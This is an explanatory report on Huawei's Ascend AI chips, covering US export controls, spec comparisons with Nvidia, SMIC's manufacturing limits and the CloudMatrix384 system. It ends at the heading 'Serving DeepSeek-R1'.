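# Huawei's Ascend chips and whether US export controls are creating a Chinese rival to Nvidia

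## The dispute, the chips and the export controls

Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs the Ascend line of AI chips, which are processors built to train and run artificial intelligence models. Ascend competes with chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the field. Since 2019, the United States has limited what Huawei can buy, and since October 2022 it has also limited which chips Nvidia can sell in China. Since 2025, companies, officials and analysts have argued over whether these export controls hold Huawei back or turn it into a serious competitor.

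Critics of the controls, including Nvidia, say the controls strengthen Huawei. They argue that if American law keeps Nvidia out of China, Chinese companies that would have preferred its chips have to buy Ascend instead. Their money then pays for the next Ascend, their engineers make software run on it, and eventually Huawei sells the result abroad. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has encouraged this view. *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ren asked the New York Times to pass on Huawei's thanks to Donald Trump for sanctions that had pushed the company into self-reliance. Nvidia and Ren could be right, but both have an interest in the argument. Nvidia wants to sell in China, and Huawei gains if Washington believes that sanctions have backfired.

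Supporters of the controls, often called China hawks, answer that a captive market is worth little to a company that cannot supply it. McGuire makes this case in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire argues that Chinese factories make far fewer AI chips than Chinese companies want, and a small fraction of what Nvidia sells, because the controls keep the best chipmaking equipment out of China. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If that is right, Nvidia chips sold to China would mostly add to China's supply, because Huawei would still sell every chip it could make. McGuire takes Huawei's low output as evidence that the controls work.

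### What "rival" could mean

The two camps disagree partly because they tend to use "rival" to mean different things. It helps to split the word into four claims that can be tested against evidence.

One claim concerns how good an Ascend is compared with the Nvidia chip a buyer would otherwise choose. US export rules usually measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Huawei rates its Ascend 950DT at 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 8,000. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, has roughly twice that. But TPP measures a chip's maximum performance, and a chip that spends half its time waiting for data, or that runs on poor software, delivers much less. A buyer may also care more about a whole system of linked chips than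 about any single one. Judging quality therefore requires measurements and users' experience as well as data sheets.

Another claim is about the total computing power Huawei produces in a year. Because chips differ in performance, analysts convert output into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same rated performance. A million chips half as fast as an H100 come to 500,000 H100-equivalents. This measure has the same weakness as TPP, since it assumes every chip runs at its rated speed.

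Market position also matters, meaning who buys Ascend chips and how much of their spending goes to Huawei. China and other markets need separate assessments. Huawei could win a large share of Chinese sales just because Nvidia is absent, while winning customers in Malaysia or Brazil who can choose between the two suppliers is a harder test.

The last claim is that the controls caused whatever position Huawei now has. Testing it would require knowing how Huawei would have done if Nvidia had gone on selling freely in China, which nobody can observe. The Chinese government wants to reduce its dependence on American technology in any case, and it might have steered buyers towards Huawei even without the controls.

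Huawei's chip quality, output and market position do not by themselves show what effect the export controls have had. Huawei could lead the Chinese market with weak, scarce chips simply because Nvidia has left. The controls could have added billions to Huawei's sales and still left it years behind. Huawei might also catch up with Nvidia some day through government money and good engineering that would have existed without the controls. Epoch AI's figure of less than 4%, even if exactly right, therefore does not refute the critics, whose main claim is about where Huawei is heading and why. Nor would a large Huawei share of Chinese sales show that the controls had created a company able to compete with Nvidia outside China. Supporters who credit the controls with Huawei's weakness are also making a causal claim that needs evidence.

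### How an AI chip is built and made

The word "chip" can mean a die, which is a single bare piece of silicon, or a unit, which is a finished, packaged AI processor that may contain several dies. Confusing the two leads to wrong counts. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, contains two logic dies, so a million dies are enough for at most half a million 910Cs.

The logic die does the computing. It contains many small arithmetic units, which are useful only while numbers keep arriving. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies those numbers. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory dies, and they place the stack right beside the logic die. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which links them through thousands of tiny connections. Epoch AI notes that ordinary memory, connected through a circuit board, moves far less data per second. The logic dies,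 memory and interposer together make up the package. Because the largest printable die measures only about 850 square millimetres, designers who want more computing power put several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, join two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

One company usually designs a chip and another makes it. The designer sends its files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry uses lithography machines, which project patterns of light, to print the circuits layer by layer onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It then cuts the wafer into dies. Each generation of manufacturing technology, called a process node, is named in nanometres. A smaller number means finer printing, so more transistors (tiny switches) fit into the same area. By Epoch AI's figures, the best Chinese foundry's process can fit only about half as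 many transistors into a given area as the one used for Nvidia's newest chips. The foundry lacks the most advanced lithography machines because the export controls keep them out of China. Older machines can still print finer features if the foundry exposes a layer several times, but this slows production, raises costs and creates more chances for errors.

Specks and flaws land on a wafer more or less at random, and one in the wrong place can ruin a die. The share of dies that work is the yield. In the simplest model it is $Y = e^{-DA}$, where $D$ is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and $A$ is the area of the die, so yield falls steeply as dies grow. Suppose a foundry has 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre (a made-up figure, for illustration). Then 26% of dies work at 665 square millimetres, about the size of each logic die in the 910C, and 45% work at 400 square millimetres,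 about the size in the newer Ascend 950. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer. Epoch AI thinks this is the likely reason that Huawei made its dies smaller. Smaller dies leave less silicon per chip for arithmetic.

The last step is packaging, which combines the logic dies with memory and has its own yield. Failures at this stage are expensive because they can waste good dies and good memory together. Because each chip needs both, the scarcer part limits how many Huawei can finish. McGuire cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could have had enough logic dies in 2025 for about three times as many chips as it had the memory to finish.

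Nvidia designs its chips and has them made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest foundry. Huawei also designs its chips and relies on other companies to make them. Its main domestic manufacturer is SMIC, China's leading foundry, although TSMC made many of its earlier dies. Huawei's main hope for Chinese HBM is CXMT, China's largest memory maker, but CXMT was making very little of it at the start of 2026, and Huawei has relied on stacks from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Programmers use the chips through a software layer, which Nvidia calls CUDA and Huawei calls CANN. CUDA is much more mature, so a company that moves to Ascend has to spend engineering time on the switch as well as buy the chips.

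### Two kinds of control

US export controls include two policies that have opposite effects on Huawei. Chip controls limit the sale of finished AI chips to China. They keep Nvidia's best products out of Huawei's home market and so, other things being equal, raise demand for Ascend. Input controls limit what China can buy to make its own chips: lithography and other equipment, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the services of advanced foreign foundries. They restrict how many Ascend chips Huawei can make and how good those chips can be.

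The captive-market argument is an argument against chip controls, and someone who accepts all of it could still want the input controls kept or even tightened. Ren's thanks to Trump, even taken at face value, are also weak evidence about what would happen if Nvidia could sell its best AI chips in China again. The campaign of Trump's first term aimed to cut Huawei itself off from advanced chips and foreign telecoms networks, and it came years before Washington stopped those Nvidia sales.

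### Input controls, 2019 to 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, placed Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List with effect from 16 May 2019. It later added 46 more. Anyone who wants to send a listed company an item covered by US export rules must first get a licence. BIS published the original rule, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 21 May.

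That left a large gap, because Huawei's chips came from Taiwan. Huawei legally bought the original Ascend 910 from TSMC in 2019 and 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips*. On 15 May 2020 BIS closed the gap by widening its "direct product rule", under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with certain American technology or software. Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department Modifies “Direct Product Rule”* explains that a foreign manufacturer that knowingly supplied Huawei with such chips now broke US law unless it had a licence. Orrick's *Commerce Department Expands Export Controls Regarding Huawei* (2020) describes the rule as aimed at foundries in East Asia, of which TSMC was the leader. Goods already in production could still ship until 14 September 2020, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues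 Interim Final Rule Addressing Foreign-Produced Direct Products*. After that, Huawei had lost TSMC as a lawful supplier, but McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

The rules had singled out Huawei until October 2022, when BIS targeted Chinese chipmaking in general with a single rule covering advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. The first Trump administration had already begun to restrict equipment sales, and the Biden administration went much further, while allied governments added their own limits. The United States restricted HBM in December 2024, the same month as BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, which also refined the controls on chipmaking equipment. It had now restricted all the main things needed to make an Ascend: the foreign foundry, the tools for a domestic one, and the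 memory.

### Chip controls, 2022 to early 2026

The same rule, published on 13 October 2022, set technical limits that stopped sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia promptly designed new chips that stayed just inside the limits. BIS tightened them in a second rule, published on 25 October 2023 (Lichtenbaum, 2025, *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*). From 17 November 2023 the licence requirement also applied to Chinese companies abroad, so a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, needed a licence just as its parent in Shenzhen did. BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026, after an earlier policy change had left the point in doubt (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*).

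Nvidia responded to the 2023 limits with the H20, a deliberately weakened relative of its H200. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, which halted sales. The government notified Nvidia directly without publishing a rule, and the public learned of the restriction from Nvidia. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

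On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration went further and announced that it would allow sales of the H200. McGuire says the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power and attributes the decision partly to worry that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor. The critics' argument had therefore influenced policy by then. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied for months before the change.

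The legal change came on 15 January 2026, and it was narrower than "allowing sales" suggests. Until then BIS had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China with a presumption of denial, meaning that it expected to refuse. The new rule, in the Federal Register (2026), replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits that let in the H200 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD. The conditions are heavy:

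- The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delays and that the sale will not divert foundry capacity from them.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen who uses the chips, including anyone who uses them remotely.

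Exports to Chinese companies' operations in third countries still faced a presumption of denial. The arrangement also allows a recent type of HBM into China inside finished, licensed H200 chips, although the United States forbids anyone to export the same memory there separately. Beijing held back most of the imports, and by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping.

### Rules on using Ascend, and on renting Nvidia

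BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), dated 13 May, warns that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips anywhere in the world risks breaking US law.

General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, finance or service an item while knowing that someone broke the export rules in connection with it. Under these rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. Advanced Chinese chips almost certainly depend on American design software or on equipment derived from American technology, so sending the design to the foundry and sending the finished chip back to the designer would each have needed a licence. BIS considers it highly probable that nobody obtained one. By saying so publicly, it gave every company in the world the "knowledge" that the prohibition requires. The only stated exception is for people who obtain a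 chip solely to analyse or test it.

It is less clear how far the prohibition reaches. Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, reports that BIS officials have told industry groups that even updating software that supports an Ascend chip counts as servicing it. He finds the legal basis for that position unclear. The guidance matters mostly outside China, because a cloud provider in the Gulf or South-East Asia that also buys from Nvidia has much more to lose than a Chinese internet company with no American business. If Ascend chips sell poorly abroad, their quality may therefore be only part of the reason.

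The other measure restricts remote access to chips. For years, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent time on them in a data centre abroad. BIS released the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s, far below the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a leading model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that linked data centres count together, so operators cannot easily avoid the rule by spreading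 customers over several sites. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will reach restricted buyers. American-owned companies that report their shipments are exempt. As an input control, the rule also gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a designer in a restricted country falls outside the controls. It formally scraps the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that the government never enforced.

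In the critics' view, the remote-access rule closes one of the last legal ways for Chinese companies to avoid Ascend, and so enlarges Huawei's captive market. Supporters would say it takes away computing power that Huawei cannot replace. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so 2026 sales and production figures can show very little of the rule's effect.

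## Chip specifications and roadmaps: Ascend against Nvidia

By the companies' own ratings, Huawei's newest AI chips, the Ascend 950 series, do arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, but their memory compares much better. How far behind Huawei looks therefore depends on whether one compares arithmetic speed or memory. It also depends on which Nvidia chip one uses for the comparison, since Nvidia cannot legally sell its best chips in China.

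The table uses the manufacturers' ratings. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second. Chips can work with numbers of different lengths. Numbers stored in 4 bits are much less precise than those stored in 16, but they take up less memory, and a chip can process more of them per second. Memory capacity limits how large a model one chip can hold, and memory bandwidth limits how quickly the chip can read the model from memory.

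| Chip | Available | Rated compute (PFLOPS) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 2023 | about 0.39 (16-bit) | about 6,250 | 64 | about 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | early 2025 | 0.78 (16-bit) | 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 (plan) | 2 (8-bit), 4 (4-bit) | 16,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
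| Ascend 970 | 2028 (plan) | 4 (8-bit), 8 (4-bit) | 32,000 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 0.30 (8-bit) | 2,400 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.98 (8-bit) | 15,800 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 1.98 (8-bit) | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 (8-bit), 13.5 (4-bit) | 54,000 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 35 (4-bit) | 140,000 | 288 | 22 |

Most of the Ascend ratings come from a Huawei keynote, Xu (2025), *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the memory figures for the later chips. The 910C combines two 910Bs in one package, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025), so the 910B's compute and bandwidth are half the 910C's.

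### Why the 2026 chip scores below the 2025 one

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. This puts chips that use different number lengths on one scale. If a chip handles several lengths, the US rules use the highest TPP. The choice of length often doesn't affect the result, because halving the length usually doubles the speed. The Ascend 950 does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 8,000 at either length.

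Xu did not give a speed for a single 910C, but he said a system of 384 delivers up to 300 PFLOPS. That works out to 781 trillion operations per second per chip, or a TPP of 12,500 at 16 bits. TrendForce's figure is close, at about 800 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. Huawei's 2026 chip therefore has a TPP 36% lower than its 2025 chip, which is odd for a company that is supposedly catching up.

The oddity comes partly from how performance is measured. According to the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, the 910C cannot do 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. A company whose model runs well on 8-bit numbers would have to use the 910C's 16-bit mode, at 0.78 PFLOPS, while the 950 would give it 1 PFLOPS, or 2 if the model tolerates 4-bit numbers. The 950 is therefore faster for that company, but it is probably a good deal slower for anyone who needs 16-bit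 arithmetic, which is still common in training.

But the 950's two logic dies also have 40% less total area than the 910C's, a slightly bigger fall than the one in TPP. Smaller dies account for practically the whole drop in TPP, so the question is why Huawei shrank them.

Epoch AI's explanation is yield, since TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature. McGuire draws a harsher conclusion from the switch to SMIC. He thinks SMIC may be struggling to make advanced AI chips and possibly made few or none of the earlier 910B and 910C dies. On his reading, the 950 is the first fair sample of what China can make.

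Both explanations could be true, but they have different implications for Huawei's prospects. A designer with a tolerable process might still choose small dies to get more working chips from each wafer, then combine more of them later. It would be worse for Huawei if the foundry could not make large dies at all. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that Huawei had to cut back an early version of the 910C, possibly because of manufacturing trouble. This gives McGuire's view a little support, but it is thin evidence about SMIC's process in 2026.

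SMIC makes the 950PR on N+3, a newer process and its densest, according to a Chinese report relayed by TrendForce. But the 950's TPP per square millimetre is only about 6% higher than the 910C's, which makes up for little of the lost area. Huawei seems to have used transistors for features that TPP doesn't measure. It added 8-bit and 4-bit formats, strengthened the units that handle long lists of numbers, and added support for a programming style close to the one Nvidia's chips use.

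The 950PR has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth because fast memory is scarce. Huawei calls the chip's memory low-cost HBM of its own design, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to the low-power kind found in phones than to true HBM. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces the answer piece by piece (decode). Decode needs high bandwidth because it rereads the model from memory for every piece, while prefill needs mostly arithmetic. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and saves its fast memory for the 950DT, which is meant for decode and training.

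Both versions, however, have the same compute dies and therefore the same TPP, so memory cannot directly explain the drop. If only HBM had been scarce, Huawei would have had good reason to pair each stack with more computing power. It used less, which suggests that usable logic silicon was scarce too.

The 950PR that customers can buy is weaker still than the one in the keynote. Huawei released it in the first quarter of 2026, as promised, on a card called the Atlas 350. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) lists the card at 1.56 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic, with 112 GB of memory at 1.4 TB/s, compared with the keynote's 2 PFLOPS, 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s. That is a TPP of about 6,240, half the 910C's. TrendForce still lists the chip on the card at 2 PFLOPS, so the card's power or cooling may be limiting its performance.

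### How large is the gap?

In December 2025 McGuire compared the best chip each company sold, or planned to sell, in the first half of each year from 2023 to 2029. Measured by TPP, Nvidia's best was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he projected that the gap would reach seventeenfold by the second half of 2027. In 2026 Epoch AI found a 6.75-fold gap between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's 950, which it expected to grow to about 17.5-fold in 2027.

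The two starting points differ mostly because they use different Ascend chips. McGuire used the 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time. The B300's TPP of 54,000 is 4.3 times the 910C's and 6.75 times the 950's, so Huawei fell further behind on this measure just by replacing its flagship. The projections' close agreement about 2027 is weaker evidence because both rely on Nvidia's and Huawei's published roadmaps. If either company misses its dates, both projections will be wrong.

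The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia tuned it for, and 4.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but it has only twice the memory capacity and bandwidth. Training and prefill depend mainly on arithmetic speed, while decode, which is a large part of the work of serving a public chatbot, usually depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

The gap is narrower still per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 gives 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but both chips give 0.2 GB/s of bandwidth per dollar. The Ascend price is a guess, so the bandwidth comparison could change. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing tight supplies of components. If $20,000 was the price before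 the rise, the B300 now gives 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar. But a Chinese company cannot legally buy a B300 at $40,000, and a smuggled one presumably costs more.

For the argument over export controls, the more relevant comparison may be with the chips Washington has let Nvidia sell in China, such as the deliberately weakened H20. Huawei claims that the Atlas 350 is 2.87 times as fast as the H20 in 4-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware objects that nobody can verify this, since the H20 does not support 4-bit arithmetic, but the claim is plausible because the Atlas 350's TPP is 2.6 times the H20's. The H20, though, has 2.9 times the Atlas 350's memory bandwidth. A customer doing prefill would therefore prefer the Atlas 350, while one doing decode would prefer the H20.

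The H200 has twice the 950DT's TPP and 20% more bandwidth, with nearly the same amount of memory. This supports one part of the hawks' case, that a Chinese lab allowed to buy H200s in 2026 would have got a better chip than Huawei could offer, at least on paper.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. The lag varies by specification. The 950DT has not yet matched the arithmetic speed of the H100, from 2022, but it has as much memory as the H200, from 2024. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970 to be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 in peak speed. The B200 arrived in late 2024 and Huawei plans the 970 for 2028, which suggests that Huawei would be matching Nvidia's pace of improvement with a delay of about four years. Even with a constant delay, the ratio of Nvidia's performance to Huawei's can grow if Nvidia's chips improve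 faster now than they did four years ago.

### The ceiling set by SMIC's process

According to Epoch AI, SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects this twofold difference to last until 2030, because China is unlikely to produce its own advanced lithography machines before then. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by only about 20%, to 137 million.

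Huawei plans to quadruple its chips' speed between the 950 and the 970. If the 970 uses SMIC's N+4 process, denser transistors will supply a factor of 1.2. Epoch AI concludes that the remaining factor of 3.3 must come from larger dies, more dies per package, or both, and describes the roadmap as mostly a packaging roadmap. For example, putting four dies of the 950's size in one package would double the 950's speed without any improvement in SMIC's process.

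Huawei has room to put more silicon in each package. The 950's two dies have a combined area of about 800 square millimetres, which is close to the size of each of the two logic dies in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Some of the present gap therefore comes from the amount of silicon in Huawei's packages rather than its quality. But every extra die uses up some of SMIC's limited output and makes a packaging failure more likely and more expensive.

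Nvidia can enlarge its packages too. TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times that of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Nvidia's gains from packaging add to those from its denser transistors, so packaging can make Huawei's chips much faster without necessarily reducing the ratio of Nvidia's speed to Huawei's.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks logic dies on top of each other. The transistors stay the same size, but two layers of them fit in the same area of the package. Signals also travel shorter distances, because a short connection between layers can replace a long wire across the die. The layers need a huge number of connections, so manufacturers use hybrid bonding, which presses tiny copper pads on the two dies directly together.

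Huawei is starting with phones. It reports that its folded 2026 phone chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up 54% from 155 million the year before. It also reports 41% less power use and a 13% higher top speed, but Epoch AI points out that Huawei measured the two gains at different settings, so a phone cannot have both at once.

Dies are easier to stack in a phone chip than in an AI chip. A phone chip gives off perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip gives off hundreds, and heat from the lower layer of a stack is hard to remove. Phone dies are also smaller, so a larger share of them work. In an Epoch AI example where 70% of phone-sized dies work, about half of two-die stacks would be good, but only about 1% would be with dies of 800 square millimetres. The same arithmetic gives about 12% for dies the size of the 950's. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones would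 avoid much of this loss, though the bonding can still fail.

The first Ascend with LogicFolding is due in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, planned for 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on a much finer TSMC process. Epoch AI calculates that this would temporarily raise Nvidia's advantage in transistors per unit of area from twofold to nearly fourfold.

LogicFolding is still the most interesting item on the roadmap for judging the effect of export controls. Huawei has aimed its effort where the rules are loose. Most machines for bonding two layers fall outside the controls, and China has long experience in packaging. But the controls do cover some of the tools for improving yield and for going beyond two layers, which Huawei would probably need to reach its 2031 target of 400 million transistors per square millimetre.

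### The 960 comes forward

At its Huawei Connect conference on 17 September 2026, Huawei brought forward the launch of its Ascend 960 series, which its 2025 roadmap had scheduled for the fourth quarter of 2027. Huawei now plans to release the 960DT, for decode and training, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, as AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports. It still plans the 970 for 2028, with a 980 to follow in 2029.

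Huawei brought the 960DT forward without lowering its ratings. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) lists 2 PFLOPS in 8-bit and 4 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic, as planned, and *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (ServerNews, 2026) lists 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s. The 960PR may do better than planned. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports twice the expected 4-bit performance, which would be 8 PFLOPS if the expected figure was the 4 PFLOPS on the old roadmap.

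This changes the projections for 2027. Epoch AI's figure of 17.5 is the ratio of Rubin's 35 PFLOPS to the 950's 2 PFLOPS. Once the 960DT is on sale, the ratio falls to 8.75. McGuire projected a seventeenfold gap when Nvidia planned to release a stronger chip, Rubin Ultra, in 2027. Epoch AI now expects that chip in 2028. The gap widens whenever Nvidia releases a chip and narrows whenever Huawei does, so neither 17.5 nor 8.75 shows a trend. Even at 8.75, Huawei would be further behind than it was when McGuire wrote.

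The new date matters more for the comparison with the H200. McGuire expected Huawei to need until the end of 2027 to beat the H200. The 960DT would match its TPP and double its bandwidth in early 2027, and 9.6 TB/s is well above the 6.5 TB/s limit for case-by-case review of Nvidia's exports under the January 2026 rule. If Huawei delivers and Washington does not raise its limits, the best Ascend will soon be better on paper than any chip Nvidia has a realistic chance of selling in China. Critics of the controls can fairly point to that, but it would show that the limits are low by 2027 standards, not that Huawei had caught up with what Nvidia sells elsewhere.

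There are reasons to discount the announcement somewhat. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) reports that large systems built around the 960 will not go on sale until the third and fourth quarters of 2027, so customers who want a complete system gain much less than nine months. The release date also doesn't show how many chips Huawei can make. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted it cannot meet demand, and that some of its numbers still lack a data sheet. Still, Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same process as the 950, so if a chip twice as fast arrives early and in quantity, Huawei's packaging must be working better than sceptics assumed.

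### What the ratings leave out

All these ratings are maximum speeds. Epoch AI believes that Nvidia's better software makes its advantage larger in practice than in the ratings. McGuire cites an estimate by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that the 910C reaches about 60% of the H100's performance, although its TPP is nearly 80% of the H100's.

Performance ratings also leave out power use and reliability. The Atlas 350 card draws up to 600 watts, while an H100 draws up to 700 and has two and a half times the TPP. McGuire adds that Ascend chips have a reputation as less reliable than Nvidia's, which matters a great deal in training, where one failed chip can interrupt thousands of others.

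Most of these omissions make Huawei look stronger, but one makes it look weaker. Large models run on many chips at once, and Huawei connects far more chips into a single fast system than Nvidia does. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, argues that the "effective gap is narrowing" because of such systems, even though Nvidia's best single chip remains far ahead of Huawei's.

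## CloudMatrix384 and larger systems: published measurements

Huawei makes up for weak chips by using more of them. In the 2025 keynote that introduced the chip roadmap, Xu said that mainland China would lag in chipmaking technology for a relatively long time, so Huawei had to work with the process nodes it could get. It therefore builds "SuperPoDs", machines in which hundreds or thousands of chips work as one computer. The first one for AI, the Atlas 900 A3, joins up to 384 Ascend 910Cs. Huawei Cloud offers it as CloudMatrix384, and most analysts use that name for the hardware too.

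Adding chips only helps if they can exchange data quickly, because chips that share one model sit idle while they wait for each other. A conventional cluster has fast links between the chips inside a server and much slower links between servers. Engineers call the group of chips on the fastest network a scale-up domain. CloudMatrix384's domain includes all 384 of its chips, while the system it is usually compared with, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, has a domain of 72 Blackwell chips in one rack.

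### How CloudMatrix384 works

The fullest description of CloudMatrix384 is *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs AI models for customers. According to the paper, the machine fills 16 racks. Twelve of them hold a total of 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs and four general-purpose processors. The other four racks hold only network switches.

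The network, UnifiedBus, has two layers. Switches inside each server connect its processors to one another and to the switch racks, where every switch chip has 48 ports, one for each server. The links leaving a server can carry as much data as the links inside it, so the network is "non-blocking", meaning all the chips can send at full speed at once. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within one, and that the extra delay is under a microsecond.

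Copper cables cannot carry such fast signals across 16 racks, so Huawei uses optical fibre, with transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) count 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip, in their SemiAnalysis analysis, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. The transceivers add to the system's cost, draw power and sometimes fail. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with a similar optical network in 2022 but never put it into production, because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei had more reason to accept those drawbacks because its chips were weaker.

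UnifiedBus also pools memory, so any Ascend can directly read the memory of any other and the ordinary memory attached to the CPUs. This helps with chatbots because a model processing a prompt (the prefill stage) stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, that it can reuse when the user sends a follow-up. Many serving systems try to send the follow-up to the server that holds those results, but in CloudMatrix384 any chip can fetch them. When 90% of a prompt was already in the cache, prefill ran 2.28 times as fast as without caching. Fetching the cache over UnifiedBus made prefill up to 1.52 times as fast as fetching it over the ordinary data-centre network.

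The design is particularly well suited to mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which is a word or part of one. Most of its layers contain 256 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Each chip in a small system has to hold many experts and run them in turn, whereas each die in a large system can hold a single expert, so the experts work in parallel and no die has to reread much of the model. The drawback is heavy communication between dies, because in each of those layers every token has to be sent to eight experts, which could be anywhere in the machine, and the results have to be sent back.

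Zuo and colleagues measured 152 microseconds to send tokens to experts on 256 dies and 149 to collect the results. DeepSeek's software took 194 and 360 microseconds on 256 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. Huawei's network was clearly faster, but the H800s were communicating over an ordinary cluster network, so the comparison doesn't show how CloudMatrix384 would do against an NVL72.

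### Serving DeepSeek-R1

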